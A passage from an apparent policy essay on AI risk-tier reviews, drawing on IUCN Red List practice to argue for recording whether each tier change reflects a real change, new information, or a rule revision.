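They also found that it can be a mistake to review an item more often because it changes more often. Suppose a company can do a total of two reviews a year across two systems, one of which changes 0.5 times a year and the other 12 times. With one review each, the systems are up to date 79% and 8% of the time, an average of about 43%. If the company divides the reviews in proportion to the changes, both are up to date only 16% of the time, because the fast-changing system gets nearly all the reviews and is soon out of date again.

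A company should still oversee the second system, which may well be the more dangerous one, but yearly review is the wrong way to do it. The company could instead put the system in the stricter tier permanently or require a fresh check before each update goes live.

### Recording why a tier changed

Each review record should give the old tier, the new tier and the reason for any change. IUCN requires assessors to mark every move as genuine, meaning the species' situation has changed, or non-genuine. Non-genuine moves include those due to better information, incorrect data, a misreading of the criteria or a revision of the criteria.

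When a species changes category because of both a real change and new information, the move counts as genuine only if the real change would have been enough by itself. In one of the guidelines' examples, the estimated population of an endangered species rises from 150 to 400, which puts it in a lower-risk category. The move is genuine if the known population grew from 150 to 350 and surveyors discovered another 50 animals. If the known population grew only to 200 and surveyors discovered another 200, the reason for the move is new information.

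An AI scheme could use similar codes to distinguish a change in the system, a change in its use or setting, new information about an old risk, a correction, and a change in the rule. With such codes, the US Department of Homeland Security would have had to choose one when it moved the visa database out of the high-impact category, and outsiders would know whether the database itself had changed.

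Codes like these are easier to apply when the criteria stay the same. The IUCN wanted to keep its criteria stable so that constant revision wouldn't hide genuine changes, according to its *Red List Categories and Criteria, Version 3.1*. The criteria haven't changed since 2001, though Akçakaya and colleagues count 16 updates to the guidelines for applying them. New guidance can also change a species' category, but assessors have to record when it does.

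The bird assessments published in 2024 show how much the reason codes can matter. IUCN (2025) reports 4,742 reassessments, in which 101 species moved to a lower category of threat and 38 to a higher one. Only seven of the moves down were genuine, compared with 25 of the moves up, so a reader without the codes could mistake the totals for good news about birds.
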